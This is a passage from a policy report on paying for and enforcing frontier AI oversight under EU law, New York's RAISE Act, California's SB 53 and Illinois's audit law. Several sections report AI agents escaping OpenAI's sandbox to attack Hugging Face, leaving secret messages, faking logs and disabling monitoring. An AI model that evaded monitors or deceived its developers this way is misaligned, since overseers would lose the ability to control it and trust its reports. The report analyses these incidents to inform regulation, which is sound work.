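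The Digital Services Act fee is unusual even among the EU's technology laws. PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee* reports that the Commission did not intend to charge for enforcing its competition rules for the largest platforms, although some members of the European Parliament wanted it to. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, write that the bodies enforcing EU digital law are chronically under-resourced and exposed to political pressure. A fee could ease the shortage of resources by giving the AI Office its own income. It would do less about political pressure, because the Commission would still decide whether to use its powers against a particular company.

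The cost need not be an obstacle. In 2025 an official cost the Commission about €238,000 on average, including office space and computers. At that rate, the 100 safety staff that the code of practice's drafters asked for would cost about €24m a year, or €2.4m each if ten developers split the bill equally. With so few payers, though, exemptions would matter much more than they do for online platforms. If four developers made losses and paid nothing, the other six would owe €4m each.

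User numbers would also be a poor way to divide the cost of supervising AI models. A powerful model used only for a company's own research has no outside users, but it may need more scrutiny than a popular chatbot. Dividing the cost by the computing power used in training would reflect the risk better, but the regulator would have to rely on developers to report those figures. Revenue is easier to check because auditors already examine it, and New York uses it to help identify the developers that pay its assessment.

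## New York: registration, quarterly reports and a share of the regulator's costs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the largest frontier developers to pay a share of the regulator's costs, register with the state, publish safety plans and report regularly on the risks of the models they use internally. The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises New York's banks and insurers.

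The Act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in New York, so it covers developers based elsewhere if they serve customers there. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

### How the governor changed the bill

The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025. A New York governor can sign or veto a bill but cannot rewrite it, so governors often sign on condition that legislators pass agreed changes afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on those terms on 19 December 2025, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. She complained in her signing memorandum that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance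 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Legislators introduced the changes on 6 January 2026 and passed them on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amending act, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the entire earlier article and replaced it with a new one. Much of the new wording came from California's law, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that several provisions of the original survived. The table compares the two versions, using details of the 2025 bill from MultiState and IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

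| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100m | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for groups earning over $500m a year |
| Dangerous models | No release if the developer determines that the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
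| Scale of harm in view | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 72 hours, to DIGIT |
| Maximum penalty | $10m, then $30m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Dedicated office, registration and fee | None | All three |

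The ban on releasing dangerous models, which looks like the sponsors' greatest loss, depended on the developer's own judgement that the risk was unreasonable, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. A company could have complied by not reaching that conclusion. The final Act requires a large developer to describe in detail how it handles ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside testing and the security of unreleased models. The developer can be penalised for breaking this framework, but it still decides how demanding the framework is.

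The cut in penalties matters more. A $1m fine is 0.005% of a $20bn annual turnover. The European Commission could fine a company with that turnover up to 600 times as much under the AI Act.

In return, the sponsors got a permanent regulator. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a statement from the two sponsors, presents the new office, "funded by fees on developers themselves", as an improvement on California's law. The sponsors also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. They accused technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill or weaken the bill.

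Hochul had the stronger position because a veto would have left the sponsors with nothing unless two-thirds of each house voted to override it. She wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to Government Technology. Companies also wanted alignment, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed it as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A developer already complying with California's law therefore has little extra to publish, but New York adds registration, a fee and dealings with DIGIT.

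### Registration as a condition of doing business

Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the company's names, main address, New York offices and three contacts (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially.

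The statement must also identify the company's owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer, and everyone who held such a stake in its owner or a predecessor in the past five years. If the parent is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50% or more. Most large listed companies have no such owner, so a developer that names a dozen investors while private may name none after going public. Investors in a private company often influence its decisions without outsiders knowing who they are, which may be why private firms must disclose more. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

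The bar on unregistered developers resembles a licensing requirement, but a developer only has to complete the form and pay to register. Section 1428 gives DIGIT no power to refuse a registration because a model is dangerous, whereas a bank must satisfy its supervisor that it is sound before it may open.

After a hearing, a company that fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. The Act separately allows the attorney general to seek up to $1m when a large developer fails to transmit a required document, which arguably includes the disclosure statement. A general New York law also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop persistently illegal business conduct, which is probably the larger threat to a company that refuses to register at all. When the state opened its registration portal, a spokesperson declined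 to explain how it would act against companies that did not register, according to The Paypers.

### Dividing the bill

The Act charges large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering it, but it doesn't state what the shares should be proportionate to. The costs could be split equally among the companies or according to their revenue, their computing power or the hours officials spend on each of them.

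Suppose the office costs $15m a year and six developers have registered. A and B are technology conglomerates, and the other four mainly sell AI. The table shows an equal split, a split by the revenue of each developer's whole corporate group, and a mixture in which the developers share $6m equally and $9m by revenue.

| Developer | Group revenue | Equal shares | By revenue | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
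| A | $400bn | $2.5m | $10m | $7m |
| B | $150bn | $2.5m | $3.75m | $3.25m |
| C | $30bn | $2.5m | $750,000 | $1.45m |
| D | $15bn | $2.5m | $375,000 | $1.23m |
| E | $4bn | $2.5m | $100,000 | $1.06m |
| F | $1bn | $2.5m | $25,000 | $1.02m |

An equal split costs F a hundred times as much as a split by revenue, and saves A $7.5m. The shares also depend on how revenue is defined. If DIGIT counted only AI revenue, and A and B had $20bn and $10bn of it, A's share would fall from $10m to $3.75m and C's would rise from $750,000 to $5.6m. Specialist AI companies therefore have a reason to argue for group revenue, and conglomerates for AI revenue. Google has made a similar argument in Europe, where it wants the cap on its supervisory fee to depend on its Irish subsidiary's income.

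The Act contains no cap and no exemption for companies that make a loss, so New York will probably avoid the redistribution that has caused trouble in Europe. It exempts developers with revenue of $500m or less, so a company that had raised billions of dollars but not yet sold anything would pay nothing. As in Europe, each company's bill depends on the others. If one of the six left New York, each remaining company's equal share would rise from $2.5m to $3m.

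The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) has long billed the firms it regulates. According to its 2025 testimony, it pays for its operations through such assessments and takes no money from the state's general fund. For insurers, the general funding law set out in CounselStack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* also uses the words "pro rata", but bases the assessments on the premiums they collect.

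Cryptocurrency firms are a closer precedent. The state began licensing them without the power to charge them for supervision, and the legislature added that power in April 2022, as Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* explains. DFS then chose a formula that charges part of the cost by firm size, measured by the value of the currency a firm holds for customers and the number of its transactions, and divides the rest equally. The mixture in the table is a simplified version of this formula. DFS sends these firms four estimated bills a year and a final correction, and gives them 30 days to pay, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*.

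The penalty for not paying is unclear. The $1,000-a-day penalty applies to missing or false statements. For unpaid assessments, the office may levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". If this is just the debt, a company that refuses to pay a $2.5m assessment and loses at the hearing owes $2.5m, and has had the use of the money in the meantime. If it is a penalty on top of the debt, the company owes $5m.

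The daily penalty is also poorly matched to the size of the assessments. On the equal split, a company would have to go unregistered for almost seven years before its daily penalties added up to one year's share. On the revenue split, it would take 25 days for F and 27 years for A. The power to add the unpaid assessment to the penalty therefore provides most of the incentive to register, at least for the larger companies.

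### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

Every three months, or on another timetable agreed with DIGIT, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

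These summaries address a gap in Europe's code of practice, under which a company may never write a full report on a model it uses only internally. They also give officials something to ask about. But a company has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and it has to make only those its own safety framework commits it to. That framework must describe how the company assesses and manages the risk from internal use.

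According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, current DFS guidance requires each summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter. If the first summary covers the first quarter in which the law is in force, it will be due to DIGIT by 30 April 2027.

### Reporting an incident within 72 hours

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe so, so it cannot gain time by keeping an internal investigation open. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The first report can be short, and the company may amend it as it learns more. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

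The definition of an incident is much narrower than these deadlines suggest. It covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

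Based on the public facts, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control, because it injured nobody. The last item might apply if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get out of their test environment, but the company would be the first to judge whether they had and how much this raised the risk. New York might therefore not receive a report of the kind of event that has worried officials most, even with the fastest reporting deadline among the American states.

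### Confidentiality, new rules and penalties

Incident reports and reports on risks from internal use are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. DIGIT must also restrict access to the internal-use reports to authorised staff. It may pass reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. From 2028 it will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

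Confidentiality removes one reason for firms to keep quiet, because journalists and opponents in court cannot simply request the file. Firms may still worry about the attorney general, whose office brings the cases for penalties. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit to lead enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). DIGIT can fine a company over its registration but not over its safety practices. This division of powers might make companies more willing to talk to DIGIT, but only if they believe that a frank report will not go straight to the attorney general. The Act does not assure them of that.

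The attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. A company that missed all four quarterly summaries in a year could owe $10m, with $1m for the first and $3m for each of the others. The deterrent against a single omission is weak. If a company expects a one-in-four chance that an unreported incident will be discovered, a $3m penalty costs it $750,000 on average, and reporting could easily cost more than that in delays and lost customers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty section covers only large ones.

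The Act also allows DIGIT to write regulations. The office may consider additional reporting or publication duties, including on what companies do after an incident and on sending their safety frameworks directly to the office. This could become the most important provision in the law, because it lets officials ask for more information as they learn what they are missing. New reports would also add to the fee, because companies pay for the staff who read them.

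### What DIGIT has announced so far

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and told large developers to register by 1 January. Its published guidance covers deadlines in some detail, and Infobae reports that its official page explains when the 72-hour clock starts. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that the governor's September announcement told developers they would have to pay assessments. The National Law Review guide gives dates and amounts for most other duties but says only that assessment payments "require attention".

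The state has budgeted $10.4m for the Act's computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If DFS recovered all of that from six developers in equal shares, each would pay about $1.7m. The computer systems are partly a one-off cost, but staff costs will probably rise as the office hires. On 21 September, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who joined as deputy director. He is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Existing DFS staff had already begun the work, and the state planned to hire more people but had not said how many.

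DIGIT will get technical help from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the companies' safety frameworks. The centre has $55m in donations and capital. If that money pays for the most expensive experts, the developers' bills will be lower than the full cost of oversight.

The office's wider role could cause arguments about the fee. Hochul first presented DIGIT as the overseer of New York's AI and digital technology laws in general, according to the National Law Review, but the Act lets DFS charge developers only for administering the Act. If an engineer spends half the week on chatbots for children, half of that salary should come from other funds. The fee also covers "indirect costs", which leaves room to disagree about rent, computers and managers. Google raised the same kind of objection to its European fee.

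### What a bank supervisor would do differently

DFS has powers over banks that DIGIT does not have over AI developers. Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting head, described DIGIT to legislators in February as "a stand-alone office supported by DFS" (Asrow 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). But the Act places the office within DFS and has it report to the department's head, so its staff will work alongside people who supervise financial firms.

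In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues for extending that approach to AI companies. Supervision gives officials continuing access to a firm's private information and wide discretion in responding to it. Bank examiners read loan files and interview managers even when they don't suspect a violation. They give the bank a confidential rating and list the problems they want it to fix. At the next examination they check whether it has fixed them, and they can restrict its business if it hasn't. The approach suits an industry whose risks change faster than officials can write rules for them.

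Suppose a developer's quarterly summary states that its monitoring software catches nearly all attempts by internal AI agents to evade oversight. A bank-style examiner would ask for the test logs and talk to the engineers who ran the tests. If the examiner found that the company had switched off monitoring for its fastest research agents, they could privately give the company thirty days to turn it back on, without anyone having to prove a violation and without a public case.

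Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT would have only the summary. It could send questions to the company's registered contact, who is "responsible for receiving inquiries", but the Act does not explicitly require the company to answer. It also does not authorise inspections or access to models. The attorney general could investigate, but could sue only over a misleading statement or a broken promise. DIGIT's power to create new reporting duties would close some of this gap, but would not let anyone inspect the company.

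DFS's work on cryptocurrency is encouraging for those who want supervision. Asrow, who ran that work before leading the department, testified that DFS tripled its cryptocurrency team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected over $200m through enforcement. These are her own figures, and they measure activity more than safety, but they show that the department can build a specialist team for a new industry within about four years. The power to charge the firms for their supervision, which also dates from 2022, presumably helped.

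The comparison with banks is weaker in other respects. Examiners can measure a bank's capital and cash against agreed ratios and compare the bank with many similar ones. AI safety has no equivalent of a capital ratio, and DIGIT will oversee only a handful of firms that differ greatly from one another. Banks also depend on the state for their charter and on federal deposit insurance to reassure their customers, so they take a supervisor's private displeasure very seriously. An AI developer needs only access to New York's market, though that market includes many of the world's largest financial firms.

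Supervision can also fail where it is well established. In March 2023 New York closed Signature Bank, which DFS supervised, after a run by depositors. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which had collapsed two days earlier, found that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on weaknesses they had identified. Supervisors who meet a firm every month may also come to share its managers' view of its problems, and managers may expect this if the firm pays the supervisors' salaries.

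### Proposals to strengthen the Act

State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the Act's sponsors, has proposed two bills that would add outside checks. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which he introduced in May, would make each large developer hire an independent verifier every year to check whether it was following its own framework. The developer could choose the verifier but could not make payment depend on the result. From 2029, DIGIT would have to accredit verifiers. DIGIT and the attorney general could read the verifier's full report on request.

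Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a broader bill, RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that state-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices, and that companies would report quarterly on how much of their AI research they had automated. The bill would cover any frontier developer that had spent over $1bn on its models in three years, which would bring in well-funded companies without products. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers so that companies cannot run "circles around them".

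The new bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research, where this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. That would give the office a far stronger bargaining position than any fine in the present Act. As with the power to delay a launch, the office could use it to win large concessions even when the evidence against a company was weak. The bill would raise the fines by charging the present maximum for every day a violation continues. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* calculates that a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90m. The legislature had not passed either bill by early December.

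### The federal threat

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. When Hochul announced DIGIT's first employee, a White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

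An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the RAISE Act conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example by overburdening trade between states. Hochul's bargain makes that harder to argue, because California also requires most of what New York makes companies publish. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the laws of New York, California and Illinois, which also requires outside audits, together have created a de facto national standard for reporting. In late November the firm was still advising clients that New York's Act would take effect on 1 January.

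Congress is the more serious threat, since it can override state law directly. Crowell & Moring note that its new majorities have promised to legislate on AI, though they could as easily set a minimum standard that leaves the states free to go further. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT may recognise a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as New York's. A developer that follows the federal rule would then satisfy the state's rule too, as long as it sends DIGIT a copy of each report. The Act makes no similar arrangement for registration or the fee. If Congress set up its own regulator and left state laws standing, developers could end up reporting incidents once but paying for both regulators.

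## California and Illinois: incident reports and outside audits

California and Illinois regulate the same developers as New York, but neither has set up a specialist supervisor or a fee to pay for one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, copies most of California's law and also requires developers to hire an outside firm for a yearly audit.

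### The fee that California dropped

California came close to having a fee-funded AI regulator. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and to remain able to shut down their models. Early drafts also created a Frontier Model Division that could charge developers fees, including one for filing their certificates of compliance. The fees could not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. In California, a higher charge would generally count as a tax and need a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature.

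In August 2024 legislators replaced the division with a board inside an existing agency, and they seem to have dropped the fee as well. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the most expensive models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

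Wiener's second attempt became SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 after further cuts. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators answered opponents by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100m to $500m, and removing a power for the attorney general to adjust definitions by regulation. The committee also recorded that several kinds of incident now had to cause actual harm to be reportable. The last two changes mattered most in 2026, because the law set a high threshold for reporting that officials could not lower.

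### What reaches the state

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. As in New York, imminent dangers fall under a 24-hour rule, and large developers send the office quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

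The office must review these reports, but SB 53 does not authorise it to demand documents, question staff or test a model. Only the attorney general can seek the Act's civil penalties, which reach $1m per violation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes the law's logic as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government the means to verify their claims. The law's provisions for verification are much less developed than those that rely on trust. An official who doubts a summary has to persuade the company to explain it or the attorney general to investigate.

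Employees are the main check on what a company leaves out. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a covered employee who tells the attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers about a violation of the Act or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

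The weak point of California's AI whistleblower protections is that they cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the coverage, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer on another team who notices an agent outside its test environment must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. If the escape was not a reportable incident, concealing it from the state may not have been illegal, so the engineer's report may not be protected.

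### Whether the summer's intrusions were reportable

SB 53 has one advantage over the EU's AI Act: it covers a developer's own development and use of a model, so companies cannot argue that research and testing fall outside it. The difficulty is with its four kinds of critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois also adopted.

| Reportable event | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic models' entry into outside systems |
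|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or bodily injury | No known tampering with weights, and no injury | The same |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, but the damage came nowhere near $1bn | The same |
| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | Nobody was hurt |
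| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable | Unlikely, because a configuration error had already given the models internet access |

The fourth clause therefore decides whether OpenAI had to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* in July, when OpenAI had published little. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but might equally have tried every available route to solve the task without hiding anything. The exclusion for tests probably did not help OpenAI, because it had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena considered the last requirement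 the hardest to meet, because an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries is far from a catastrophe.

Later evidence strengthened the case for reporting. At the end of August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. Mission Local reports that it found agents leaving secret messages for each other and faking parts of their activity logs. Faked logs are hard to explain as anything but deception, most likely of whoever monitors the agents. It is still unclear whether the episode showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which OpenAI would be the first to judge.

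The state has agreed with the company on this point. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He was probably right, given the facts then public. But the investigators have since published their findings, and the office does not appear to have announced any reassessment.

The required contents of the report also discourage developers from filing in doubtful cases. A developer has to explain why the incident qualifies, so under the fourth clause it must state in writing that its model deceived it and has become more dangerous. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, but it lacks the assurance in the EU's code of practice that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

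### What the first year produced

California has not published how many incident reports it has received. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised summaries of them from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

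The first public complaint came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it had promised. SB 53 makes such breaches punishable. Chief executive Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that extra safeguards were necessary only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which this one lacked. According to Fortune (2026), the company relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The attorney general does not seem to have acted on the complaint. A vague framework is harder to enforce than a precise one because the company that wrote it has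 a strong claim to know what it means.

In response to the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. News accounts list two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which depends on SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered others by testing models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a company spokesman saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

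The investigation produced information that SB 53 had not. The state's complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), puts the number of times agents escaped OpenAI's control in tests at more than 80, by the company's own admission, and the number it had made public at 27. The figures are OpenAI's own, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Officials still learned of more than fifty unpublished incidents within seven weeks of a subpoena.

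Some of those cases may fit SB 53 better than the Hugging Face attack does. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a higher risk of catastrophe.

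Older law also gives Bonta more leverage. Unfair competition carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and he has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled. On that basis, each defendant could owe $250m in penalties if 100,000 users were misled. The state is also asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An AI developer in California therefore faces more legal risk from a false public assurance than from a missing incident report.

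### Attempts to widen the reporting duty

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had already accepted the consequences of public disclosure, so it had little to lose from a rule that made quieter rivals disclose too. The aerosol maker that gave up chlorofluorocarbons early was in a similar position. OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it defines a serious incident by harm to a third party, so it would probably miss agents that disabled only OpenAI's own monitoring.

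In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, and they published their proposals on 18 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would have to report more kinds of incident, the deadline would shorten from 15 days to 48 hours, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 2 December that Newsom planned an order letting agencies prepare to apply such laws before the legislature passed them.

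The broader definition matters more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI revealed its part in the attack on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended, so a 15-day limit would not have delayed the news. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a report when an event would change officials' understanding of the risk, for instance because it was unexpected or exposed a security failure. They would keep the first notice short and let officials ask for details later, since nobody can know in advance which details will matter. Officials would need investigative powers to do this, which the Office of Emergency Services lacks.

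### Illinois's auditors

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Because it uses California's definition of such incidents, it would probably not have required a report of the summer's intrusions either. The law also introduces audits, requiring large developers from 1 January 2028 to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

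Because the developer "retains" the auditor, it is in charge of the relationship. It chooses the auditor, agrees the contract and pays the bill. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must be independent and experienced, have access to all the materials it needs, and respect the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report.

This kind of audit tests whether a company does what it promised. Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. Such an audit would be useful in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where an auditor could see the internal tests behind OpenAI's answer. The auditor would not have to say whether the framework was strict enough.

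New York's legislators removed a similar requirement during negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In Illinois the technology industry lobbied hard against audits, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Both companies already work with outside evaluators, so the rule would cost them less than it would cost a rival that does not.

An auditor that depends on its client for income has a reason to soften its findings. In a hypothetical example, an auditor has five developers as clients, each worth $2m in future profit. If it reports a serious breach, there is a 50% chance that the developer hires someone else, so honest reporting costs it $1m on average. If it softens the report and is found out, it loses all five clients, worth $10m. Softening is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. With only two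 clients, the auditor would have $4m at stake, and the threshold would rise to 25%. Raising the fee doesn't change these thresholds, because it increases both losses in proportion.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories would want to keep working with them. A company can also limit what outsiders examine. Mission Local reports that in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities in May, and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The investigators were open about these limits, but readers of their report still could not learn what OpenAI knew and when.

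### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether such pressure corrupts audits comes from Indian factories. The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and the plants chose and paid their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

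- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid every auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate fixed in advance.
- Independent technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of their particulate readings just under the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference rather than the choice of auditors.

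The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a plant from the middle to about the 42nd percentile if emissions followed a bell curve. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

### Few clients, few auditors

Central payment of auditors would be the easiest arrangement to apply to AI. A state could bill developers for their audits, as New York bills them for its regulator, and pay the auditors itself. The sums would be manageable because the firms are few and wealthy. California's November proposals would move partly toward this. CalMatters reports that the state might license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, and have officials assign them to companies.

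The same proposals would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge would give companies another reason to prefer a cheap audit. California would probably also have to treat it as a tax, because CalCompute does not regulate anyone. A levy that paid for the audits themselves would avoid both problems.

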